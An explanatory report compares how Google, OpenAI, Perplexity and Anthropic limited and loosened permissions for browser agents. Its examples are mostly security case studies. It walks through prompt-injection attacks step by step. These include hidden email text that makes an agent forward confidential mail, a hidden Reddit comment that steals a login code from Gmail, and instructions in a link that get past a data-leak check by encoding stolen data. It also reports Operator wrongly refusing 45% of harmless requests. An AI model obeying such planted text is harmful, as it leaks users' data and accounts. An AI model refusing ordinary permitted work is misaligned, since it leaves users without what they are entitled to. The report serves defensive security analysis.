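# How Anthropic, Google and Perplexity staged permissions for their browser agents, compared with OpenAI

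## What a browser agent is allowed to do, and why companies limit it

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites to do tasks such as filling a shopping cart, copying figures from a supplier's portal or answering routine mail. Much of this happens while the user is signed in, so the agent can do most of what the user could do in those accounts. This access makes browser agents useful, but it is also why the companies that sell them have released them in stages, with limits that they later loosened.

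Google showed its first browser agent, Project Mariner, in December 2024. It later added Gemini Agent and, in January 2026, a mode of its Chrome browser named auto browse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched Operator in January 2025, followed by ChatGPT agent and then Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as Atlas's final day. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, its replacements are a browser within the ChatGPT app and an extension, or add-on, for Chrome. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its browser, Comet, in July 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built only a Chrome extension. It began in August 2025 as a pilot named Claude for Chrome and is now called Claude in Chrome.

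### How the agent works

In a browser agent, the model proposes actions based on a picture or description of the page, and ordinary software carries them out. Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Gemini models, describes this cycle in four steps. First, the software sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model then returns an action, such as a click at a certain point or text to type. The software carries out that action in the browser. Finally, it takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or is interrupted.

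Operator worked the same way. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop of perception, reasoning and action in which the model considers current and past screenshots and actions. That memory lets it notice that a click went wrong and try something else. It also lets content from one page influence what the agent does on the next.

Some browser agents read a page's Document Object Model (DOM), a structured text version of the page that the browser holds, instead of screenshots or alongside them. This matters for security because the DOM can contain text that a person looking at the page wouldn't see.

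### A planted instruction in the inbox

To illustrate the danger, Anthropic describes a user who asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor inquiry, but it also contains instructions, in white text that the user cannot see, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies.

An agent that reads the page as text receives those sentences with the rest of the message, whatever colour the letters are. If the model treats them as part of its task, it will next propose searching for "confidential" and forwarding a series of messages. The software will carry out these actions like any other clicks. The agent can then return to the meeting requests, and the user gets the drafts and may notice nothing.

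Prompt injection is text planted in a page, email or document that an agent mistakes for an instruction and follows. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents together as input, and has to tell which words are the user's instructions when it chooses its next action. Companies train their models to favour the user's words. This helps but does not solve the problem. Writing for Google's Chrome security team, Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a model is inherently vulnerable when it reads untrusted pages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

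An attacker can also plant instructions without owning a website, by putting them in a product review, an advertisement or a comment on someone else's post, or by emailing the user. A successful attack can do more than leak mail. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in Atlas, and one of the attacks it found began with a planted email. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI says a successful attack could also send money or delete files in the cloud.

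These are demonstrations and hypothetical cases, not reports of victims. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) said the company had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on a large scale.

### Why the same-origin policy does not stop it

Browsers already have a strong defence against hostile websites. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading or acting on another website's content. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give the exact rule. The origin of a page *w* is a triple taken from its address:

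*o(w)* = (scheme, host name, port number)

Two pages on the same host share an origin if both load over http on the usual port, 80. If one of them loads over https or from port 8080 instead, their origins differ. A script running on one page may read another page's data only if the two pages share an origin. So if a user has a bank open in one tab and a malicious site in the next, the malicious site's scripts cannot read the account balance.

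But the same-origin policy restricts only scripts, so a user can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. A browser agent can do the same because it acts with the user's access. It can read the bank's page, retain what it read, and type it into the other page. No script has crossed from one origin to another, so the browser finds nothing to block. Wang and colleagues argue that the planted text in effect becomes a script that the agent runs.

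In the inbox case, the agent searches, opens and forwards mail within a single origin, the mail site, so the policy never applies.

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found an attack of this kind that worked on Comet, and in *Agentic Browser Security* they called the same-origin policy "effectively useless" against such attacks. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. The phrase is a little too strong, since the policy still stops ordinary scripts in an agent's browser, as it does in any other. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) say more precisely that once an agent can reach across sites, the separation between them is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

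A browser agent can leak data without any attacker. Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, on a page that displayed a second site inside a frame. They asked the agent to summarise the page and write the summary into a text box on it. In every run, the agent copied private data from the framed site into the outer one. They saw no such leak when the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no planted text, so the failure seems specific to frames.

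### Four measures of permission

A company that can't promise its agent will ignore planted instructions has to consider how much the agent could do if it followed one. Companies set four kinds of limits: who gets the agent, which accounts and sites it can reach, which actions it may take, and who approves each step.

Restricting who gets the agent is the crudest of these. It limits how many people are at risk while the company learns, but leaves the agent as easy to deceive as before. OpenAI released Operator as a research preview, a limited release that it describes as a test, and only to Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* listed the Plus, Team and Enterprise plans as next. OpenAI released the agent in Atlas more widely, offering it to Plus, Pro and Business users from the first day, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

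Reach probably matters more for any one user. A cloud browser runs on the company's computers, apart from the user's browser and its saved logins, so an agent there can misuse only the accounts the user signs in to there. An agent in the user's own browser may start out logged in to all of the user's accounts. Companies limit this reach with site permissions, which are settings for which websites the agent may read or act on. Claude in Chrome lets a user allow a single action or approve a site permanently, and lets an employer's administrators block sites for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. OpenAI's Atlas had a logged-out mode for tasks that needed no account.

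Google's design for Chrome goes further. Parker describes two lists of origins for each task, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. Chrome can withhold content from all other origins from the model, and a gatekeeping component that is not exposed to untrusted web content must approve additions to the lists. This would give the agent something like a same-origin policy, although Google's first version included only the second list.

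Companies block some actions even on sites the agent is allowed to use. Operator declined banking transactions. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files or mail, regardless of what the user has permitted. It also bars the agent from carrying out instructions found in emails or web content, but unlike the other rules, the model can follow this one only if it first recognises the injection.

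Claude in Chrome now has three approval modes, in which the user, a model or nobody approves Claude's actions. In manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will visit. Once the user accepts, Claude works within the plan and asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In automatic mode, a model checks each action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude works without pausing for approval or having its actions automatically checked. In every mode, Anthropic still requires the user's explicit permission for a few things, including changes to the permission settings.

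Every company asks the user to approve some actions, usually through an action confirmation, in which the agent pauses to ask before a consequential step such as making a payment or sending a message. Operator asked before it submitted an order or sent an email, and it also required the user to watch it work on email sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to older research on security warnings, which found that people often miss them and become less cautious when prompts are frequent. A second model can check the agent's actions without becoming less careful over time, but an attacker may be able to fool it as well as the model that acts. Google tries to prevent this by limiting what the checking model sees. As Parker describes it, this model receives only a minimal description of the proposed action, never the raw page, and vetoes any action that does not serve the user's stated goal.

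A company can be fast on one of these measures and slow on another. When Anthropic began its pilot in August 2025, it admitted 1,000 Max subscribers and put others on a waitlist, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users*. OpenAI had opened Operator to every American Pro subscriber seven months earlier, so Anthropic was much slower to give users access. But Anthropic moved faster on reach, because Claude worked inside the user's own Chrome with its existing logins, while Operator ran in a cloud browser where the user had to sign in again.

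### What an attack success rate measures

When companies loosen these limits, they often justify it by citing the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. If 14 of 1,000 planted instructions work, the rate is 1.4%. The rate depends as much on the attacks used in the test as on the agent.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when two such rates can be compared. Its main example is jailbreaking, in which the attacker writes to the model directly to make it break its rules, but the paper argues that the same reasoning applies to other attacks. A rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as a success, which goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under. If two tests differ on these points, comparing their rates is like comparing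 the share of patients alive after two years on one drug with the share alive after three years on another. Even when the definitions match, each test must also measure what it is meant to measure, and an unreliable judge of what counts as a success can prevent that.

The number of tries alone can greatly change an attack's reported success rate. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a company could truthfully publish either figure for the same agent.

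In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for its model Claude Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August 2026, gives a rate of 16.7%, about twelve times as high, for the same model with the strongest safeguards from November 2025. Anthropic had replaced the old test with stronger attacks from professional testers because no attack in the old test succeeded against the newest models. It had also changed the grading and let the model reason at length before acting, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole increase.

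Results from different companies are even harder to compare. VentureBeat put OpenAI's published figure for GPT-5.5 beside Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, against known attacks on the connectors that link the model to other services. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, which rewrites its attacks as it goes, and reported that 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. If OpenAI's score were converted to a failure rate of 3.7%, its model would look far safer than Claude without safeguards and several times less safe than Claude with them, but neither ranking would be meaningful because the tests were different. A valid comparison would require running the same attacks on both models, with the same number of tries and the same judge.

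## The first browser agents from Google and OpenAI, December 2024 to July 2025

Google and OpenAI released their first browser agents within two months of each other. OpenAI ran its agent in a cloud browser from the start, while Google began inside the user's own Chrome and had moved to a cloud browser by July 2025.

### Project Mariner

In December 2024, Google gave a group of trusted testers an experimental Chrome extension called Project Mariner. Google's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (2024) describes Mariner as a research prototype that read the pixels on the screen and page elements such as text, code and forms. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of complete tasks on real websites, though Google acknowledged that it was slow and not always accurate.

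Google's prototype could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and it asked for final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as a purchase. Restricting the agent to the active tab kept its work visible to the user, but did less to limit what it could access, because the user might already be signed in to an email account in that tab. Google said it was training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over those planted by attackers, but it didn't report how often attacks succeeded.

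By the time Google opened Mariner to paying subscribers in 2025, it had moved the agent to virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on its own servers. According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, users had to be adults in the United States who subscribed to the AI Ultra plan through a personal account. Each could run up to ten tasks at once, if capacity allowed. A user cannot keep ten tasks in one active tab, so Google provided a live view of each task, a written list of steps and a replay. The user could pause a task, cancel it or take over the browser at any point. Users could still teach Mariner through the Chrome extension by recording and narrating a task, which Mariner turned into steps it could repeat on the virtual machines.

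Mariner asked for confirmation before steps such as accepting terms of service or completing a financial transaction. It could hand the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details, and it had safeguards meant to make it refuse prohibited requests. Google warned that these features might not always work. It advised users to supervise Mariner closely when they were logged in to sensitive accounts, but described nothing that would stop a task when the user looked away.

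The advice mattered because Google encouraged people to sign in. In one example in Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner*, the agent finds a furniture order in the user's inbox and then hires someone on Taskrabbit to assemble the furniture. In another, it finds a family recipe in Google Drive and adds the missing ingredients to an Instacart cart. In both tasks, the agent carries information from a private account to an outside site, which is also what an attacker would want it to do.

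Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026. In March, Wired had reported that Google was moving some of the team to higher-priority projects. According to The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*, Google confirmed the changes and said the expertise would go into other products, including Gemini Agent. PC Mag, quoted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), reported that the closure came without warning. In its parting message, Google directed users to Gemini Agent, and the only reason it gave was that the technology was moving to other products.

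Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) linked the shutdown to the computing power needed to process screenshots, which made agents like Mariner slow and error-prone, and to the growing popularity of OpenClaw and Claude Code, agents that can edit files and write code. It did not mention prompt injection or any security incident.

### Operator

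In early January 2025, The Decoder relayed a report by The Information that concerns about prompt injection had delayed the launch of Operator, OpenAI's first browser agent. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had recently criticised Anthropic for releasing an agent without proper safeguards, months before Anthropic brought Claude to Chrome.

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 for Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator was trained to ask the user to take over when a site required a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that checks for a human visitor). OpenAI said it did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed during a takeover. This kept the password from the model, but Operator could still act in the signed-in account once the user handed the browser back.

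OpenAI required users to supervise Operator on email and financial sites through a feature called watch mode. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This ensured that the user was present, though not necessarily paying attention.

OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse some tasks outright, including banking transactions, stock trading and high-stakes decisions such as judging a job application. It refused 94% of such requests in a test built from synthetic examples. But this caution also led Operator to wrongly refuse 45% of harmless requests on a standard ChatGPT test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

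Some of these limits guarded against the model's own mistakes rather than attackers. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, and found 13 troublesome errors. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two cases of email labels removed in bulk, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm actions cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

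OpenAI tested the model on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Instructions in its prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model's rate was 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed the failures by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning.

The 23% figure is hard to read as a forecast. OpenAI chose cases that had already worked against its models, which should push the rate above what a random sample of attacks would give. But nobody rewrote those attacks to beat the final version, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI's outside testers looked for new weaknesses, but OpenAI had told them to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and they sometimes used mock websites and emails instead. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst case.

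A second model, the monitor, checked the screen and paused Operator when it detected a possible prompt injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts collected from testing sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. OpenAI also reported that after testers found new attacks in one session, it raised the monitor's catch rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The 79% figure may be the better guide to how well the monitor catches new attacks.

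Even in OpenAI's own example of a successful defence, much still depended on the user. An email in a Gmail inbox contains an instruction, addressed to Operator, to take a survey. Operator stops before opening the link and asks the user whether to go ahead, but it says the email is "from you" when it came from an attacker. A user who trusts that description might well approve.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, its newer reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model was susceptible to 20% of the same injection scenarios, down from 23%, a difference of about one of the 31 scenarios. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, and before every financial transaction in the test. It refused 13% of harmless agent tasks, down from 30%. OpenAI did not change the monitor, which it called the primary defence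 against injection.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had said it would offer Operator to more subscribers once it was confident in the product's safety and usability at scale. On 17 July 2025, it added Operator's abilities to ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and began giving access to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro. Pro users got 400 messages a month and the others 40. Enterprise and Education customers were to follow within weeks, while users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait longer.

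The agent had more tools as well as more users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it had a visual browser like Operator's, a faster text-only browser and a terminal for running code. Connectors let it read data from services such as Gmail and GitHub, so it could summarise a user's inbox, but the user still had to log in through the cloud browser before it could act on the site. Users could also set finished tasks to repeat, for example every Monday morning.

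OpenAI said the agent was riskier overall than Operator, even with stronger safeguards, because it had a wider audience and more tools. It turned off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations so that an attacker could not extract it, and limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets. Watch mode stayed on for email and banking, and the agent was still supposed to refuse bank transfers.

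OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the results of four injection tests. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against each model, whereas OpenAI published the share that each model resisted.

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempts to steal data, text browser | Not reported | Not reported | 0.5% |
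| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation, visual browser | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Fetching private data and then leaking it, visual browser | 42% | 25% | 33% |

OpenAI generated the text-browser cases synthetically, while the visual-browser tests drew on scenarios that human testers had found. This probably explains part of the gap between 0.5% and the other figures. All four tests covered the model alone, without the product's monitors, confirmations and watch mode, so a third of such attacks would not necessarily have worked on a real user.

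Still, the comparison with Operator is fairer than most because OpenAI ran the same tests on successive models. ChatGPT agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both tests of data theft. Without the number of test cases, it is hard to tell whether a gap of two points, or even eight, is more than chance. There is no sign of improvement against data theft, which matters most to someone signed in to a mail account.

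The new agent also refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator. But in a separate test, it asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The model itself was not clearly harder to manipulate into acting against its user, so when OpenAI widened access in July, its case for safety relied heavily on the monitors and on the user's approval.

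### What a cloud browser protects

Running the agent on a separate computer limits the damage from an attack whether or not the model detects it. A browser in the cloud doesn't have the user's saved logins and can't directly open files on the user's disk. Suppose someone is signed in to a bank at home and asks a cloud agent to find a hotel. An attacker may have planted an instruction on the hotel's page to open the bank's site, but the agent will find only a login form there.

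OpenAI made a similar argument to developers in March 2025, when it began offering them Operator's model for their own software. It warned that a successful injection could do more harm on a developer's own machine, and supplied a ready-made isolated environment for running the model.

The protection does not cover accounts the user signs in to inside the cloud browser. In Google's recipe example, the user needs to be signed in to both Google Drive and Instacart, so an instruction planted in an Instacart product review could send the agent back to Drive for other documents. The same-origin policy would be no more help here than on the user's own computer. Connectors add to the exposure because they give the agent private data without any login in the browser.

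Logins can also outlast the task. In ChatGPT agent, cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in, persisted for as long as each website allowed. This saved the user from logging in again, but the agent could still have access to an account during later tasks. When Operator launched, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, advised starting a fresh session for each task. For purchases, he suggested supplying payment details only at the checkout and wiping the session straight afterwards. OpenAI gave both Operator and ChatGPT agent a button that deleted browsing data and logged the user out everywhere, but the user had to remember to press it.

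Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT agent and found conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. OpenAI reported that the combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. This was a demonstration by skilled testers, but it shows that a cloud browser could expose several accounts at once.

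### The two companies in July 2025

| Measure | Google's Project Mariner | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the agent | Adult AI Ultra subscribers in the United States | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, except in the European Economic Area and Switzerland |
| Accounts and sites | Cloud browser, with any account the user signs in to there | The same, plus private data through connectors; some harmful sites blocked |
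| Actions | Up to ten tasks at once; some prohibited requests refused | Browsing, code in a restricted terminal and scheduled tasks; bank transfers and gambling refused |
| Who approves | The user, before certain consequential steps; supervision advised | The user, before consequential steps; supervision enforced on email and banking sites |

In six months, OpenAI had expanded access from its most expensive individual plan in one country to three plans in most of its markets, while Google still offered Mariner only to Ultra subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's agent could also reach more of a user's data than Google's, but only through connectors, because both companies' browsers ran in the cloud and depended on the user to sign in.

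OpenAI's approval rules were stricter than Google's. Both companies' agents asked before making purchases, but only OpenAI described a mechanism that stopped the agent on sensitive sites when the user left. OpenAI also published test results, whereas Google's launch announcement and instructions for Mariner contained no prompt injection figures.

Despite wider access, ChatGPT agent's weekly paying users fell from an initial four million to below one million within months, according to The Decoder. By then OpenAI had also built Atlas, whose agent worked in the user's own browser and so, by default, lacked the separation that had protected Operator's users.

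## Perplexity's Comet: launch, disclosed exploits and repairs, July to December 2025

Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, and made it free to everyone within three months. Comet is a complete browser, and its agent has had access to the user's logged-in accounts there from the start. In Comet's first months, researchers got the agent to reveal a login code, shop at a fake store and follow instructions in a stranger's Reddit comment.

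### Who got Comet, and what it did without asking

Some Windows users had a beta version of Comet in June, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. At launch, PPC Land reported, Perplexity opened Comet to subscribers of its Max plan and to a limited group from a waitlist. It planned to invite more people over the following weeks. PaymentsJournal's *PayPal and Venmo Users Can Access Perplexity's Anticipated AI Browser* described early access for PayPal and Venmo customers. Comet runs on Chromium, the open-source software that Google Chrome is built on, so new users could import their bookmarks and settings and keep using Chrome extensions.

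The assistant sat in a sidebar and could answer questions about the page on screen, or take over and send an email, look up directions or buy a product. Nicoud tried it in its first week and wrote about it in *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband*. Some tasks required the user to grant access first. In BusinessGhana's *Perplexity launches Comet an AI powered web browser*, a reviewer who wanted help with a Google calendar had to let Perplexity view the screen, send emails, look at contacts and add events, and felt "a little uneasy" about it. The user gave that permission once, for Google's services. The agent needed no such permission for other sites where the user was already signed in, because it could just open them.

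How often Comet asked before acting is unclear, because testers had different experiences. In August, a reviewer for Stark Insider (2025) had it write an email, and it waited for confirmation before sending. eWeek's *Comet* reports that other reviewers saw it ask before spending money. In the security firm Guardio's tests for *Scamlexity*, Comet sometimes paid a shop with a saved card without asking. The AI Agent Index's *Comet*, an entry in a survey of agents hosted by MIT, reports that its assessors never saw a request for approval, though they could stop the agent at any time.

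Comet seems to have left much of this to the model, whose decisions varied. The index's assessors found no safety results from Perplexity, while OpenAI had published how often Operator asked when it should.

### The audit before launch

Perplexity knew about the main danger before it sold access to Comet. In April 2025 it had the security firm Trail of Bits attack the assistant. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) explains that the auditors first divided the system into two zones: the user's computer, which holds the cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which run the chat and the agent. They then examined the tools that carry data between the zones, such as those for fetching a page, controlling the browser and searching the user's history.

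The auditors used these tools to build five working exploits. In each, a user asked Comet to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant opened the user's Gmail and sent messages found there to the attacker's server. The planted text was disguised as directions for writing the summary, a security check, a system instruction or a message from the user, and these disguises often worked better in combination.

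One exploit worked only because the auditors had made typing errors in its fake warning. When they corrected the errors, the agent, to their surprise, recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. This is a good reason to be wary of any claim that an agent resists an attack if the claim is based only on its having refused one version.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Trail of Bits did not publish its account until February 2026, and did not report retesting the repaired browser. Sixteen days after the launch, researchers at Brave found that a request for a summary could still cause the assistant to access the user's Gmail. Perplexity may have blocked the auditors' specific exploits without fixing the underlying weakness.

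### Brave's hidden comment

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found the problem while comparing Comet with the agent Brave was building for its own browser. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to the model without separating that text from the user's request.

In their demonstration, the user opens a Reddit post with a comment hidden behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it, and presses the summary button. The assistant reads the hidden comment with the rest of the page and starts to follow its instructions. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and notes the email address. It then starts a new login at a slightly altered form of Perplexity's address, which counts as a different domain, so the user's existing login does not apply. Perplexity emails a one-time password to confirm the login. The assistant opens Gmail, where the user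 is already signed in, reads the password, and posts it with the email address as a reply to the original comment. The attacker can now take over the Perplexity account, though the user only asked for a summary.

Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity all worked as designed, and the same-origin policy had nothing to block.

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib made four recommendations that could have prevented it:

1. The browser should keep the user's instructions separate from page content and always treat the content as untrusted.
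2. It should check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for.
3. It should require the user's involvement in sensitive actions, and always ask right before sending an email.
4. It should isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that someone who wants a summary of a Reddit thread does not also hand over the power to open their mail.

Willison (2025) thought the proposed solutions were unlikely to work, and was pleased that people discussing the attack on the forum Hacker News understood why. He preferred CaMeL, a research design that surrounds the model with a layer meant to keep the system secure even if an attacker takes control of the model.

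Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix on 27 July, but a retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. A test on 13 August suggested that the patch worked, and Brave published on 20 August. After publishing, Brave tested again, found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again.

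Perplexity's head of communications told reporters, "This vulnerability is fixed," and said the company had worked directly with Brave to fix it, according to PPC Land. The two accounts could both be true. Brave's later note refers to "the kind of attack", so the demonstrated version may have failed while similar attacks still worked.

Brave sells a rival product and had an obvious interest in the result, but it published its dates, including those when Perplexity acted promptly. Auditors Perplexity had hired had also found much the same weakness in April. Setting Brave's motives aside, the finding looks sound.

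### Fake shops and a poisoned link

Guardio, which sells protection against scams, published its tests the same month. Two of the three needed no prompt injection. In the first, the testers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart store with a single prompt, opened it in Comet and asked the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the assistant added the watch to the cart, filled in the saved address and credit card, and completed the purchase. In others it treated the site as suspicious and refused, or left the user to finish the checkout. Guardio didn't report the number of runs, so the rate of completed purchases can't be calculated.

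For the second test, Guardio sent an email that claimed to be from an investment manager at Wells Fargo and linked to a real phishing page that had been active for several days. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link. It then prompted the user to log in and helped fill in the form. The sender used a new ProtonMail address, which the user might have noticed if they had handled the email themselves.

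In the third test, Guardio did use planted text. It hid a message on a page that supposedly held a patient's blood test results, telling the agent that it could solve the CAPTCHA itself. The agent clicked the button and downloaded a file, which was harmless in this case.

Guardio's report includes no response from Perplexity. The fake shop and the phishing email matter for judging the later repairs, because a detector that looks for planted instructions cannot catch a page that deceives only by looking like a real shop.

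LayerX, another browser security company, found that an attacker could put instructions in a link's address rather than in a page's contents. Comet let a web address carry a question for the assistant, and when a user clicked LayerX's link, the assistant treated the instructions in it as the user's own. It could then collect data from its memory of earlier tasks and from connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, and send that data to an outside server. Perplexity had a check to stop private data from leaving, but it failed when the assistant encoded the data to look like harmless text. LayerX named the attack CometJacking and demonstrated that it could steal emails and calendar invitations with one click.

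LayerX reported this on 27 August. Perplexity replied that it could see no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". After LayerX went public in early October, a Perplexity spokesperson gave a different account to Perrigo (2025), in *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*. The spokesperson said that LayerX had worded its report poorly and ignored requests for clarification, that Perplexity had later found the problem independently and patched it, and that nobody had exploited it. Even if all of that is true, Perplexity had dismissed a report of a serious flaw. In a letter of 31 October objecting to Comet's conduct in its store, Amazon (2025) cited The Hacker News' coverage of the episode, *CometJacking* (2025).

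### Free to everyone on 2 October

On 2 October 2025, Perplexity made Comet free to download worldwide. The company said millions of people had joined the waitlist, PPC Land reported. Paying subscribers received an email assistant and new background assistants that handled tasks automatically, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's AI browser "Comet" is now freely available*.

By the release on 2 October, Brave had reported for a second time that its first attack, or something close to it, still worked. Perplexity had rejected LayerX's report, and Perplexity's later statement gave no date for the patch. Brave had also reported another flaw on 1 October, the day before the release.

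This attack exploited a Comet feature that let users take a screenshot of a website and ask a question about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describe a page with instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person can hardly see. Comet extracted the words from the image and passed them to the model together with the user's question, so the text again reached the model as a command, bypassing any filter that checked only the page's text. Brave published the attack on 21 October. Its timeline for this attack, unlike the one from August, lists no reply or fix from Perplexity.

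A few days after the release, researchers at the security company ActiveFence reported that hidden prompts could make Comet show users phishing links. Perplexity first gave the finding a lower classification and then raised it, according to an update to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025). This was the second time in two months that Perplexity had underrated a report and then changed its mind.

Perplexity disputed the next report more strongly. In November the browser security firm SquareX described a little-documented interface in Comet that let built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser. An attacker who took over one of those extensions, or Perplexity's own website, could have used it to install ransomware. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* covers both sides. Perplexity called the work "fake security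 research", since the demonstration required someone to install a malicious extension by hand, and said it could not open SquareX's bug report, but it still added protections. Perplexity is more convincing about how likely the attack was, but its objection does not refute SquareX's wider point that a browser with this interface can do more damage once something else goes wrong. Perplexity also said it knew of no attacks aimed at Comet users, and none of these researchers reported one.

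Perplexity released Comet for free twelve weeks after offering it on the $200 plan. OpenAI had taken about twice as long to extend its agent, only to cheaper paid plans, and had kept it in a cloud browser. Perplexity was well ahead in both how widely it offered its agent and how much the agent could access.

### The November permission prompts

On 14 November 2025, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced that Comet would ask for permission before the assistant took over a task or made a transaction for the user. It would also show clearly when the agent was active. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* reproduces his post.

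The Hans India's *Perplexity's Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* gives more detail, but it deserves some caution because it ends with a chatbot's leftover offer to shorten it. According to the article, a user who types a request can do the task without the agent, let the agent do it once, or give the agent ongoing permission. The agent also pauses before logging in to an account or making a purchase, and a side panel shows its steps and reasoning.

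AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) describes another update that month with stricter-sounding rules. The assistant needs the user's explicit approval before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data, and Comet remembers each approval for the rest of the task. The update that added these limits also expanded what the assistant could do by letting it run several actions in parallel, and Perplexity claimed a 23% improvement in completed tasks.

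The prompts best meet Brave's third recommendation, on sensitive actions. They cover logins and purchases, but the announced pauses do not include sending email, which was Brave's own example. The prompts also partly meet the fourth recommendation, because a user who has to agree before the agent takes over is less likely to start agentic browsing by accident. However, the agent still works in the same browser with the same logins, and anyone who chooses ongoing permission will not be asked again.

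The earlier attacks give some idea of how much these prompts would have helped. Brave's Reddit comment made the assistant start a login, so a prompt at that point would probably have exposed the attack. Guardio's fake shop would have triggered the purchase prompt, but a user who believed the shop was real might well have approved. In the exploits from the April audit, the assistant read mail in an account that was already open and sent it to a web address. This involved no login or purchase, so only the broader approvals that AlternativeTo describes would have interrupted it. Even then, permission remembered from earlier in the task could have let some of these actions go ahead without a new prompt.

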